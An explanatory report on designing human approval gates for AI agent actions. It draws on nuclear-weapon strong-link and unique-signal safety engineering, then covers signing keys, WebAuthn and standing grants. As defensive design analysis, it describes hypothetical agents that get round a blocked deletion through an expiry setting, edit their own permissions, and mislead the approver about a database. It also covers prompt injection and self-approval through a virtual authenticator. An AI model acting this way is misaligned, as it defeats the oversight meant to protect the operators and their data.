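Aircraft consoles often had keyboards already, and some designers used them to enter the unique signal. Spray and Cooper analyse one such system as a pitfall. Its strong link was unusual because an electrical signal could reset it after a wrong event, so a fault might produce many attempts. Engineers assumed that a fault could last 30 days and operate the switch as fast as the mechanism allowed. To compensate, they made the pattern 47 events long.

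The pattern happened to consist of eight groups, each containing events of only one type, so the designers asked the operator for eight keystrokes instead of 47. Each keystroke was a hexadecimal digit (16 possible values) that gave the number of events in one group. Equipment further along the channel expanded the digits into events. For example, an invented code of 3, 1, 2 would become three A's, one B and two A's.

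This reduced the number of patterns that an accident could produce by a factor of at least 32,768. A sequence of 47 events has 2⁴⁷ possible patterns, or about 141 trillion, while eight hexadecimal digits have at most 16⁸ combinations, or about 4.3 billion. Only about 2% of those combinations produce 47 events. Some of the others could leave the strong link partway to its enabled position without locking it.

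The more basic fault was that the expanding equipment stored much of the correct pattern. It was built around eight groups of alternating types, which filtered out most of the wrong patterns that would otherwise have locked the strong link. For instance, a fault can easily produce a rapidly alternating sequence, which would normally cause a lock, but eight group lengths can't represent that sequence. The design therefore removed one of the most likely ways for an accident to end safely.

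It also broke the rule about individual events, because one keystroke could produce as many as 15 events. In many keyboard systems the expanding equipment was close to the weapon, so almost the entire channel carried the short code instead of the full sequence. Designers could no longer ignore how that equipment might behave in an accident.

The mathematical argument for the design assumed that all 16 digits were equally likely and that each keystroke was independent. This gave a probability of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in 4.3 billion. Cooper used a slightly more realistic model, in which one keystroke could influence the next, and got 3.7 × 10⁻³, or about one in 270. He does not claim that his figure is right either, but it is hard to have confidence in a safety case when a plausible change of assumption makes the result more than ten million times worse.

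A keyboard with two keys, one for each type of event, would comply with the rules if the operator pressed a key for every event. Spray and Cooper dismiss this as impractical for people to use reliably and conclude that designers should avoid keyboards and use the separated component.

### How convenience puts stored knowledge back

The keyboard solved a problem for crews, but it put back into the system some of the knowledge that the unique signal was meant to keep out. Cooper describes other designs from outside Sandia that made similar mistakes while trying to make entry easier or transmission more reliable.

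In one of them, an operator entered five digits and software expanded them into 48 events, enough for two separate 24-event signals. The result depended only on whether each digit was odd or even, which the designers did not notice because the software was so complicated. As a result, 3,125 of the 100,000 possible entries, or one in 32, could have operated both strong links. The two signals were also supposed to be independent, but both came from the same five digits.

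Another design added 429 software tests that all had to pass before the signal could continue. The designers expected the chance of passing them all by accident to be 2⁻⁴²⁹, a number with 129 zeros after the decimal point. But every test reported its result through the same hardware bit, so if that bit stuck at "passed", all 429 tests would pass. The tests also compared the incoming signal with stored reference values, so even when they worked, they could stop a wrong event from reaching the strong link and locking it. Cooper warns in *Communication techniques for safely transmitting and verifying unique signals* that improper use of unique signals and the patterns that verify them can create "a false sense of complacency".

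Convenience features can weaken an AI approval path in the same way. In the database example, the company might store the engineer's signing key on a server so that she can approve deletions without finding her phone. The server could then produce a valid approval when she has done nothing.

A reviewer can slightly adapt Spray and Cooper's test for stored knowledge by asking which components would need an update if the engineer replaced her signing key. The gate would need the new public key, which is harmless because that key cannot create approvals. Any other component that needed the new secret key could approve an action without her.

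Spray and Cooper rule out routinely sending the real unique signal to train crews or check the channel, even though it would be the most realistic test, because complex equipment might capture the signal and still have it when someone connects a live weapon. They recommend a regular, easily predicted test pattern that uses the same kinds of event. A second test swaps the A's and B's to confirm that the channel can carry either type at every position. Even if the equipment stores these patterns, they can't operate a strong link.

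## Deciding whether the danger is an accident or an adversary

Sandia designed the unique signal, the separated component and the rules for the channel to protect a weapon against accidents and honest mistakes, not to stop someone who wants to arm it without permission. Anyone who adapts them for AI agents first has to decide which kind of danger the approval path faces, because some features that work against a fire are useless against an opponent who can read about them.

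### A safety device with a public pattern

Because the unique signal is not a secret, Spray and Cooper could print the full pattern of one strong link in a public report. Publishing a lock's combination would help a thief, but publishing this pattern doesn't make an accident more dangerous, because it doesn't change the signals a melting circuit board might produce.

Encryption also doesn't help with accidents, because it stops eavesdroppers from reading a message, and a short circuit involves no eavesdropper. Spray and Cooper state that encryption does not improve safety in abnormal environments, although a crew may have to send the unique signal over an encrypted channel for security reasons.

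The tamper-detection features, such as the seal wire on a control, have a similarly limited purpose. In a footnote, Spray and Cooper call tamper detection a safety function, not a security function. It is aimed at "only the 'friendly fiddler'", such as a bored crew member who turns a control to see what it does. A saboteur could replace the wire, or might not care if somebody later found it broken.

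US weapons have separate coded locks, called permissive action links, to prevent deliberate unauthorised use. The Department of Defense also describes a system on some weapons that automatically damages or destroys critical components when it senses an attempt to reach them.

Confidence in protection against accidents doesn't imply confidence in protection against adversaries. Weaver cites a 2012 workshop on US nuclear weapons where most participants were not greatly concerned about the safety of existing warheads. They were much more worried about cost, command and control, and changing security threats, particularly threats to cyber security and to the controls against unauthorised use.

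### Three dangers from an AI agent

In the database example, the danger might be a software bug that turns a request to list old databases into a request to delete them, or sends the same deletion request thousands of times. The faulty program may repeat itself, but it does not use the refusals to choose a better approach.

A capable agent might instead bypass a limit to complete its task, without any hostile aim. Suppose the gate blocks the agent from deleting "orders_old". The agent is still instructed to reduce the bill, so it reads the cloud provider's documentation and finds a setting that makes a database expire after one day. It changes that setting, which needs no approval, and the data is gone a day later.

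The agent might also remove the limit itself. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific workflows with coding agents. Under its default approval policy, agents can edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without asking, but they need approval to write anywhere else in the home directory. The developers added this rule because an agent that edits its own configuration without approval could change its own permissions. It could do this while trying to fix what looked like a configuration error.

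The remaining danger is an attacker or an agent that works against the approval itself. One common method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes this from the previous danger. An outside attacker introduces the unwanted actions in AgentDojo, a test suite for attacks on agents, while the simulated agent in the paper's own study goes beyond the user's request without an attacker.

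The approver can also be the target of manipulation. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends accounting for the possibility that highly capable AI systems will manipulate poorly informed users into granting additional permissions. For instance, an agent might describe "orders_old" as a duplicate backup because the engineer usually approves deleting duplicates.

These sources of unwanted requests have different abilities:

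| Source | Can use documentation | Can change its approach after a refusal | May work against the approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire or crash in a weapon system | No | No | No |
| Faulty software | No | No, but it may repeat a request | Only by chance |
| Capable agent pursuing its task | Yes | Yes | If the approval is in its way |
| Attacker, or agent working against the approval | Yes | Yes | Yes |

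Neither faulty software nor an overreaching agent is hostile, but the agent can search for a route that works. Only faulty software therefore resembles the accidents that the unique signal was built to guard against.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, calls the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons "informative and incomplete". Participants noted that a wider variety of people could misuse AI systems or jailbreak them (trick them into ignoring their restrictions), despite safeguards. One of the report's policy options is a regime for testing AI in nuclear-related systems for "adversarial failure modes" as well as reliability.

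### What carries over

Recent research on nuclear lessons for AI gives designers of approval paths little direct help. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works, which applied nuclear precedents to four areas: the early development and governance of a new technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. All four mainly concern what governments and regulators should do. Comparing the nuclear features directly with the three dangers is more useful for designing the approval path.

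Separating the authorising information works against all three. If the agent's system does not contain the information needed to approve an action, a fault cannot release it and the agent cannot find it there. The requirement is stricter for an agent than for a weapon. A weapon's separated component may hold a public pattern, because a fire has no other way to obtain it. An approver's device must hold a secret, and the agent must not be able to operate the device remotely.

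The ban on pre-storage also applies to AI action approval, and it matters more when the system contains an agent that can search. A forgotten copy of a weapon's pattern is dangerous only if a fault happens to send it to the strong link, but an agent could use an approver's key left in a configuration file as soon as it can read the file. It could also use an unused approval that remains valid after the action it was meant for.

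Refusal by default is also worth keeping. According to Weaver, engineers design a strong link to stay in its safe state even when an accident damages it so badly that it fails. An AI approval path should likewise refuse the action if the gate crashes, loses its connection or receives a message it cannot interpret. An attacker may cause such a failure deliberately, for example by sending so many requests that the gate stops responding. If the database then accepted commands directly, the attacker would not need an approval.

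Weaver suggests that nuclear command and control could also use more fail-safe features, provided they do not make it harder to send and verify legitimate messages. AI approval paths face the same trade-off, because a gate that blocks actions whenever something goes wrong will sometimes block an urgent one that the engineer wants.

The gate should also be simple. A strong link compares incoming events with its pattern and does little else, which makes its behaviour easier to analyse. For AI agents, a simple gate also can't be persuaded. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a gate that intercepts each tool call and checks it against a written policy before it can run. The gate is deterministic, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same answer. Its median decision time was 53 milliseconds.

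Uchibeke offered a $5,000 bounty to people who could get past the defences. The trial covered 4,437 authorisation decisions in 1,151 sessions. Under a permissive policy, attempts to manipulate the model succeeded 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy, a comparable group of attackers failed in all 879 attempts.

Uchibeke works for APort Technologies, which has a commercial interest in this kind of product. The comparison is also limited because the policy changed between the two conditions, and a gate that refused every request would have stopped every attack too. Even so, the result is good evidence that a model's own judgement is a poor barrier and that a fixed rule can stop actions an attacker has persuaded the model to take. It is weaker evidence about paths that rely on human approval, because an attacker could try to persuade the approver instead.

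### What fails against an opponent who can learn

A fixed public pattern does not stop someone who can send messages to the gate, because that person can send the pattern. Keeping the pattern secret would help only until somebody recorded it. If the same message approves every deletion, an agent that finds one approval in a log can copy it and approve the next deletion itself, which security engineers call a replay attack.

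Relying on an improbable pattern fails against an attacker for a related reason. The biases of faulty equipment are unlikely to produce a well-chosen pattern, but an attacker is trying to produce it. An attacker who knows the pattern has a close to 100% chance of producing it, however well it scores on tests of balance.

Making a 24-event pattern secret wouldn't be enough if the gate allowed repeated guesses. A program that tried 1,000 patterns a second would get through all 16.8 million in less than five hours. A much longer random secret solves this problem. With 128 two-way choices, even a trillion guesses a second would take about 10¹⁹ years to cover every possibility. But an attacker may find it easier to steal the secret, exploit a bug in the gate or deceive the approver than to guess.

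Test results are also weaker evidence against an attacker than against an accident. In Uchibeke's trial, no successes in 879 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about one in 290, at 95% confidence, assuming that the attempts were independent and that future attackers will resemble those in the trial. But an attacker who finds a reliable method can use it every time and tell other people about it.

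The difference between accidents and attacks limits how far nuclear-style probability targets can apply to AI. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* proposes that countries using AI in nuclear command and control should set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, following the example of civil nuclear regulation. Such a target is useful for accidents because engineers can study how equipment and people fail. A probability for an attack is much harder to justify, since the attacker chooses the method after studying the defences.

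*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues more broadly that the field of AI safety has borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from safety engineering and redefined them until they no longer support real assurance. A claim that an AI gate is "safe to one in a million" would deserve this criticism unless it specified which failures the number covered and stated that the number excluded attacks.

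The strong link also locks after one wrong event, which is sensible when the likely cause is a damaged aircraft. If an AI gate did the same, an attacker could send one invalid approval to stop the company from approving anything else, which is a denial-of-service attack. This could be serious if the engineer urgently needed to approve the shutdown of a failing server.

*Arms Control Opportunities for Inherently Safe and Secure Nuclear Command, Control* (Forden, 2019), a Sandia report on protecting nuclear systems against hackers, lists three main cyber threats: attacks that disable weapons, false information that misleads commanders, and attacks that cause a launch under false circumstances. Designers who protect only against unauthorised arming would miss the attacks that disable weapons.

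Forden's proposal for arms-control inspections includes a less drastic form of lock-up. An inspector could identify a warhead by sending queries to a circuit inside it. The circuit would break after a fixed number of queries, so that no one could learn enough responses to build a copy. The warhead would then have to go back to an assembly facility. He argues that the limit could be high enough that normal inspections would almost never reach it.

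An AI gate can be even more forgiving. It can refuse an action with an invalid approval, slow further attempts from the same source and alert someone, while still accepting the engineer's valid approvals.

### A secret key and a fresh challenge

The usual replacement for a fixed pattern is a secret key combined with a fresh challenge, which is a random number that the gate uses only once. In the database example, it would work like this:

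1. The gate receives the deletion request, generates a random number and sends both to the engineer's phone.
2. If the engineer approves, her phone uses its secret key to sign the request and the number together.
3. The gate uses the matching public key to check the signature. It also checks that the number is the one it issued for this request and that it has not expired.
4. The gate marks the number as used, so the same signature cannot approve anything again.

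This procedure is meant to resist an attacker who knows everything about it except the secret key. An attacker who records one approval can't reuse it later, because each new approval needs a signature over a different number. The gate doesn't store the secret key, so breaking into the gate doesn't reveal it, but someone who controls the gate may be able to skip the check.

Forden applies similar cryptography to launch orders. He assumes hackers will eventually get into the command system and wants to keep them from finding the keys in a computer's memory. Each warhead would contain a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose tiny manufacturing variations produce a random-looking set of numbers that is almost the same each time it is switched on. The warhead would use these numbers to regenerate its private key when a message arrived and would never store it. The command centre would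 encrypt each order with the warhead's public key, and with its own private key so that the warhead could check where the order came from.

This resembles the ban on pre-storage, but unlike the separated component, Forden's circuit is always inside the warhead and can regenerate the key without anyone present. His method keeps the key secret, but the evidence that a person wants to launch has to come from the command centre, so he warns that the centre's private key would need extreme care. He also says that engineers need to do more research on whether the circuits would remain stable over a weapon's lifetime.

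A signature is unforgeable when nobody can feasibly produce a valid one without the secret key. This property doesn't establish what caused the key to be used. If a script has the engineer's key and signs every challenge on arrival, each signature is valid and covers a fresh number, but no person has decided to approve anything. The gate can't distinguish these signatures from the ones she made after reading a request. A longer key or a better algorithm would not help, because the script isn't forging anything.

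*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026) argues that using OAuth to authorise agents creates a similar problem. OAuth is a widely used standard that lets software act on an account by presenting a token. According to the paper, OAuth treats the token as representing the intent of the client that holds it. When the client is an AI agent, the intent that matters is the operator's, but the agent holds the credential and decides when to use it. This describes OAuth loosely, since the client is normally an application acting on a user's behalf. The practical objection is still sound, because a token that a user granted last month does not show that she wants a particular deletion today.

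A person can be deceived into deliberately signing something. Forden acknowledges that his design would not stop hackers from tricking national leaders into believing that an attack was under way. A launch order given on that belief would pass every cryptographic check. Similarly, the engineer could read a false description of "orders_old" and sign a valid approval to delete it.

With the unique signal, the evidence of human intent came from a person having to insert the component, not from the pattern. A secret key replaces only the pattern, so the approval path also needs a replacement for the insertion. The key has to be in a device that uses it only after a person does something that software cannot do for them.

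### If most failures are accidents

A company might object that keys and challenges are more protection than it needs. Its agent does routine work, nobody has a particular reason to attack it, and most of its mistakes will probably come from bugs and misunderstood instructions. A plain confirmation step that refuses by default and stores no approvals would catch many of those mistakes. Keys and challenges also add cost and new ways to fail. If the engineer loses her phone, she can't approve an urgent repair.

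The company may well be right that most failures will be unintended, but an unintended failure can still involve a capable agent that reads documentation and tries other routes. In the earlier example, nobody wanted the company to lose its records, so an incident report might call the loss an accident. But a design that relied on the agent not finding the expiry setting would have failed.

How often a threat occurs is also a poor guide to how much protection is necessary. The US limit for abnormal environments assumes that the accident has happened. The company should likewise ask how its approval path would perform if somebody attacked it or if the agent started looking for a way around it. An agent that reads email or web pages could receive an attacker's instructions on any day, without any change to its software.

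A company has more reason to design against an adversary when its agent can run code, read material from outside the company or reach the systems that carry approvals. Designing only for accidents is easier to defend when the agent can call only a few fixed tools, reads only trusted data and has no access to the approval channel. Even then, a more capable model could change the danger while the gate stayed the same, so the company would need to repeat the assessment whenever it upgraded the model or gave the agent a new tool.

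## Choosing which agent actions need a deliberate human act

A bomber crew inserts the separated component only when it is preparing to use the weapon, and the United States has not used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The act can therefore be slow and awkward with little practical downside, and any crew doing it would know that the situation was extraordinary. An AI agent, however, may make hundreds of tool calls in a day. If the engineer had to pick up a device and touch it for each one, the agent would save her little work. The touch would also become a habit, making it weaker evidence that she had made a decision.

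*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends pausing the agent only for decisions where a person's judgement would change the outcome. It warns that having a person review every action "produces rubber-stamp approvals", while reviewing none "produces unbounded autonomy". To find the decisions that need review, a designer can look at whether an action is reversible, how much harm it could do, whether it reaches beyond the organisation and how often it happens.

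### Sorting actions by their effects

Whether an action can be undone depends on the surrounding system as well as the action. If the cloud provider keeps deleted databases in storage for 30 days, the company can undo a deletion if somebody notices the mistake in that time and the agent can't also empty that storage. Designers can use this to reduce the number of requests that need the strictest approval. The company could let the agent move "orders_old" into 30-day storage with an ordinary approval, and keep the strictest approval for permanent deletion.

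The harm a tool can do often depends on its inputs. The same payment tool might send $40 or $40,000, so a single approval level for the whole tool will be too strict for small payments or too lax for large ones. It makes sense to estimate the harm assuming the request is mistaken, because otherwise an agent's good record could make a very dangerous action look acceptable.

An action that affects people outside the organisation is usually harder to correct. The organisation can restore its own settings, but it can't take back an email a customer has read, and it may not recover a payment. Those people may also never have agreed to the risk. AWS puts external communications in its higher-risk group, together with financial transactions and data deletion.

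OWASP, a software security non-profit, includes "agent goal hijack" among the risks in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*. In this attack, someone uses malicious text to change what an agent is trying to do. According to a summary by the security company Aikido, the remedies include human approval for high-impact actions and for changes to the agent's goals. Auth0, which sells identity software, discusses the same list and gives moving money, deleting records and changing system configurations as examples of actions that need a second check. Changes to goals and configurations may do no immediate damage, but they can affect everything the agent does afterwards, so a designer should judge them by what they would make possible.

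A sudden change in how often an agent requests an action can be a warning, for example if an agent that normally deletes one database a month asks to delete 20 in an hour. AWS recommends considering such signals, along with the time of day, the source of the request and recent anomalies. Frequent requests also make more work for the approver, but a dangerous action doesn't become safer because it is common. If an agent often needs to do something dangerous, the company should look for a reversible way to do it or give the agent a narrower task.

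The strictest approval should apply to any action that could do serious harm that the company cannot quickly undo, whatever its other properties. This rule is better than adding up scores for these properties, because a low score on one could hide a very high score on another. An irreversible action may be trivial, such as deleting a temporary file, and a reversible one may be serious, such as taking a hospital's records offline for an hour.

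### Software that does the sorting

Every tool call has to be checked against these criteria. An AI model could judge the risk of each request, but AWS warns against relying on a model that has read the same untrusted content as the agent. An attacker who hid instructions in a web page to make the agent delete a database could add a sentence to persuade the model judging the request that the deletion was harmless.

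AWS therefore recommends deciding by fixed rules and checking any model's opinion against them. The safest version would let the model make the required level of approval stricter but never looser. An attacker who fooled the model could then cause unnecessary approval requests but couldn't prevent a necessary one.

Fixed rules can't detect that "orders_old" contains records for a tax audit, but they can identify a deletion and send it to someone who might know. They also have to cover indirect deletions. A rule that matched only the word "delete" would miss the expiry setting in the earlier example, so the rules should treat shortening a database's life as a deletion. Any tool call that the rules don't cover should need approval until somebody has classified it.

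The software that runs an agent may limit how finely a designer can separate actions that need approval from those that don't. Amazon Bedrock Agents, an AWS service, has a feature called return of control, which hands a tool call back to the customer's application instead of executing it. The application can then inspect the inputs, ask a person or reject the call. According to AWS, a designer switches this feature on for a whole group of actions. If a group included both reading and deleting, every read would be handed back too, so it's easier to group actions by risk from the start.

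### A day with 200 tool calls

Suppose the cost-cutting agent makes 200 tool calls on a typical day. The numbers in this example are invented, but the sorting follows AWS's baseline, under which read-only operations run freely, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and higher-risk operations need stricter approval. AWS lets organisations decide what "stricter" means. It might mean several reviewers or out-of-band confirmation, which is approval through a separate channel or device from the one where the request arose. Here, the engineer has to touch a separate device that signs the approval.

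| Action | Calls a day | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Reading bills, usage figures and settings | 150 | Runs freely |
| Adding labels to servers and databases | 24 | Runs under a standing grant |
| Stopping and restarting test servers | 14 | Runs under a standing grant |
| Resizing servers that customers use | 10 | Ordinary approval |
| Permanently deleting data, or signing a year-long contract | 2 | Hardware-confirmed approval |

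A standing grant is permission a person gives once for a whole pattern of actions, often by choosing "always allow this". Without the two grants in the table, all 38 of those calls would need ordinary approval.

If the engineer spends two minutes on an ordinary request and ten on a hardware-confirmed one, her daily workload depends heavily on the sorting:

| Policy | Requests a day | Her time |
|---|---|---|
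| Every call needs approval | 200 | 6 hours 56 minutes |
| Reads run freely | 50 | 1 hour 56 minutes |
| Reads run freely and grants cover the 38 routine changes | 12 | 40 minutes |

Under the first policy, reviewing requests would take up almost her whole day. In practice she would probably stop spending two minutes on each request, and the two important ones would be mixed in with 198 that hardly ever mattered. Under the last policy, she spends half of her 40 minutes on those two requests.

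This calculation is for one agent. If the engineer supervised ten, she would receive 120 requests a day and need 6 hours 40 minutes to review them, which is nearly as bad as approving every call from a single agent. A company should limit each approver's load and recalculate that load whenever it adds an agent.

AWS recommends watching for signs of reviewer fatigue and adjusting the thresholds between levels of approval. Loosening the thresholds is reasonable if they were too cautious, but dangerous if the company moves deletions to a looser level only because the engineer is overworked, since deletions can still do as much damage as before. Adding approvers or taking tools away from the agent would be safer.

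Letting all reads run without approval also carries some risk, because a file may contain a credential and a web page may contain an attacker's instructions. This policy is easiest to defend when the agent can reach only the material it needs and can't send what it finds outside the company without approval.

### When "always allow this" is sound

A standing grant is a form of pre-storage, because the authorisation is in the system before anyone has considered the particular action that will use it. Over 30 days of operation, the two grants in the example would release 1,140 actions without anyone judging them individually.

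AWS describes this as moving human judgement from the time of each action to the time permission is granted, and accepts it for routine operations. This can even improve the judgement, because an engineer who writes a rule about test servers with a colleague may think harder than one who answers 14 separate requests between meetings.

But she can only judge what she can foresee. A grant is sound if the facts that make each action safe are known at setup and the gate can check them every time. "Restart servers in the test account, up to 20 times a day, until the end of the month" meets this condition if nothing important depends on the test account. "Delete any database that no application has read for three months" doesn't. It would have released the deletion of "orders_old" because the rule doesn't mention the tax audit, which was the fact that mattered.

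The grant should also be tolerable if an attacker controls the agent. The gate can't distinguish a test server restart meant to save money from one prompted by a malicious email. The engineer should therefore imagine the most harmful use the grant permits, repeated as often as it permits, and refuse the grant if she couldn't accept the result.

AWS recommends limiting each grant to a specific command, input pattern or resource, and making it auditable and revocable. Higher-risk operations should be ineligible for grants, or someone should have to reconfirm the grant at set intervals. AWS advises never issuing a wildcard grant, which covers all future operations of one type, whatever their inputs. Auth0 similarly objects to giving an agent a token that can "do everything" for four hours. The short lifetime gives little protection, since an agent can delete a great deal in four hours.

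An "always allow" button on an approval request makes it easy to issue a grant at a bad time. The engineer is reviewing one action and wants to get back to work, but to use the button she has to judge every similar future action. It would be better to handle new grants separately from requests to approve single actions, and to require approval for a grant at least as strict as for the most serious action it could release.

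### Small actions that add up

Sorting each tool call separately can miss a series of permitted actions that together do what would have needed approval as a single action. Suppose the company requires approval for payments of $1,000 or more. An agent could still make 200 payments of $999 in a day, spending $199,800 without asking anyone. This could happen even if the agent were only paying invoices and not trying to evade the limit.

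The gate can close much of this gap by keeping running totals. With a cap of $2,000 a day on unapproved payments, the agent would need approval for its third payment of $999. It could still spend almost $60,000 over 30 days, so the company would need a monthly cap as well. The totals should cover all the agents that can draw on the same account; otherwise, ten agents could each spend up to the caps.

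Totals work less well when the steps are of different kinds. An agent might remove the label that marks a database as important, reduce the number of backups and then shorten how long the provider keeps old data. Each change could pass as low-risk, but after all three the company might be unable to recover from an ordinary disk failure. To catch this, the rules have to depend on the state a change would leave behind. For example, they could require approval for any change that would leave a database with fewer than two backups, whichever tool makes it.

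Another remedy is to ask the engineer to approve a whole plan. She would see that the agent intended to remove the label, cut the backups and shorten the storage time, and could recognise the combined effect. This also replaces three requests with one. But the gate must then block any step outside the plan, and agents often can't predict every step before they start.

The sensitivity of combined information is particularly hard to judge. An agent might combine staff lists, travel bookings and calendars, all of which an employee may read, into a document that shows when each senior manager's home will be empty. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They ask how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent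 has aggregated, and whether the user is authorised to see the result. They also ask how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and how to link its identity to a person's for human approval.

These were questions for public comment, so NIST's work doesn't yet include guidance for designers. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses. NIST plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples, but in November 2026 the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, showed that the agency had released a summary of the responses and was still collecting comments.

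### Nuclear employment as the extreme case

Using nuclear weapons is an extreme case on every criterion. Nobody can reverse it, and the harm could be enormous and would fall largely on other countries. The decision also almost never arises, so requiring a human to make it every time adds hardly any routine work, although it may take time in a crisis.

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the official US commitments. The Biden administration promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use. Congress declared in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in executing those decisions. In a May 2026 report for a conference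 on the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, the Trump administration again promised to retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the President's decisions.

The wording from Congress covers only execution. An officer could satisfy it by carrying out a launch order by hand, even if the President had relied on an AI system's mistaken report of an attack. The administration's wording also covers the information that reaches the President, but it doesn't specify what a person has to do with an AI system's output before passing it on.

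The position became less settled later in 2026. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon had begun a review of US nuclear posture. Elbridge Colby, the Undersecretary of Defense for Policy, said officials were also looking again at the guidance on using nuclear weapons. The review could produce new wording on the human role.

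On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said President Trump and President Xi Jinping of China had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is broader than nuclear weapons, but it is weak evidence of a firm commitment, because VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included it ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI). President Biden and Xi had already affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

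None of these statements defines how much a person must do. The US Department of Defense has used "in the loop" since 2012 for weapons that need a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. A person "on the loop" can stop an automated action, but the system can proceed without their input. Nuclear-armed states have no agreed definitions or guidelines for how AI may be used in nuclear operations, according to the Arms Control Association. The group's editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls the principle of keeping a human in the loop necessary but "insufficient". A company's promise of "a human in the loop" for serious agent actions is similarly undefined until the company lists those actions and specifies what the approver has to do for each.

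## Proving that a person acted, with security keys and separate devices

Companies mostly use two technologies in place of inserting the separated component. A security key is a small device that signs a message only after someone touches it. Out-of-band confirmation sends the request to the approver's phone or another second device. Both were developed mainly for people logging in or making payments, and some of their protection weakens when an AI agent makes the requests.

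### How a security key works

*Web Authentication* (2026), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines how websites use security keys. A companion protocol from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group, carries messages between a computer and an external key. In the database example, the gate takes the place of the website.

The engineer first has to register her device. When she connects and touches it, it generates a secret key and a matching public key for use with this gate only. The gate stores the public key in her account. The secret key stays in the device, and W3C expects that nobody will ever see it, including the device's owner. The device can also supply an attestation, a signed statement of its make and model that the gate can check against the manufacturer's certificate.

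When the agent later asks to delete a database, the approval works like this:

1. The gate generates a fresh challenge and sends it to the browser on the engineer's computer.
2. The browser combines the challenge with the web address that sent it and calculates a hash, a short value that changes if any of the data changes. It sends the device this hash and the site's name.
3. The device looks for a secret key that it created for that site. If it has none, it stops.
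4. The device waits for a touch, and also for a PIN or fingerprint if the gate requires one.
5. The device signs the hash together with some data of its own, including flags that record what the person did.
6. The gate checks the signature, the challenge, the web address and the flags. It refuses the action if any of them is wrong.

Tying each key to a web address protects against phishing. If an attacker lures the engineer to a fake approval page, the device has no key for that site, so her touch produces nothing the real gate would accept.

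Many devices also include a counter that rises with every signature. If the gate receives a signature whose counter has not risen, somebody may have copied the secret key. W3C treats this as a warning, not proof, because a malfunction or messages arriving out of order could also cause it.

The device receives only a hash and does not interpret what it signs, so it would sign a challenge for a harmless deletion and one for a disastrous deletion in the same way. Connecting the signature to one exact action requires further design.

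### User presence and user verification

The user presence flag is evidence that someone touched the device, but it doesn't identify them. The user verification flag is evidence, from a PIN or biometric, that the device's registered user acted. The device checks the PIN or fingerprint itself and sends the gate only whether the check succeeded.

| Flag | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
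| User presence | Someone touched the device during this request | Who touched it, and why |
| User verification | Someone able to unlock the device acted | Which person it was, if several can unlock it, and whether they read the request |

User verification shows that the same user performed each verified approval, but W3C notes that it does not concretely identify that user. People who share a device count as one user. If the engineer tells a colleague her PIN, the gate can't distinguish his approvals from hers.

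The gate can set user verification to "required", "preferred" or "discouraged". The default is "preferred", which lets an approval succeed without a PIN or fingerprint. A company that needs evidence that the engineer herself acted has to choose "required" and make the gate check the user verification flag.

Both flags are only as trustworthy as the device that sets them. The standard permits authenticators (its general term for security keys and their equivalents) that consist entirely of software or keep their keys on a server. It also defines virtual authenticators, which developers use to test websites automatically. By default, a virtual authenticator grants every request for consent, and a developer can also set user verification to always succeed. Its signatures are valid, and its flags indicate a touch even though nobody touched anything. An agent that registered one in the engineer's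 account could approve its own deletions.

Attestation is the main protection against this. The gate can accept only devices whose attestation shows an approved hardware model. The standard lets a website skip this check, but then the website has no cryptographic proof of what kind of device holds the key.

The company should control registration at least as carefully as approval, since one false registration could allow any number of false approvals. In one method W3C describes, the employer mails the employee a preconfigured security key and sends a temporary PIN separately.

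Many consumer passkeys, which replace passwords with the same kind of key pair, synchronise through a cloud account so that people can use them on a new phone. This could put a copy of the engineer's secret key on a computer that the agent uses. One of the flags shows whether a credential can be backed up in this way, and the gate should refuse such credentials for the most serious actions.

Even with approved hardware and a required PIN, the evidence supports only the claim that a person acted. W3C defines user consent as including "reading and understanding prompts", and describes the signature as the device's assertion that the user has consented to a specific transaction. A touch sensor can't detect reading or understanding, so designers should not treat the signature as proof of consent in this sense.

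### A security key left in the laptop

Like the separated component, a security key keeps vital information in an object that a person has to bring. The key is better because it never reveals its secret to the computer, whereas the component gives its pattern to the reader, and because it requires a new touch for every signature.

However, a security key that stays plugged in is no longer physically separate from the laptop, and some models are small enough to stay in a USB port permanently. Software on the laptop may then be able to request a signature at any hour, with only the required touch preventing it from getting one. The engineer might brush the key while moving the laptop, or touch it out of habit when its light starts to flash.

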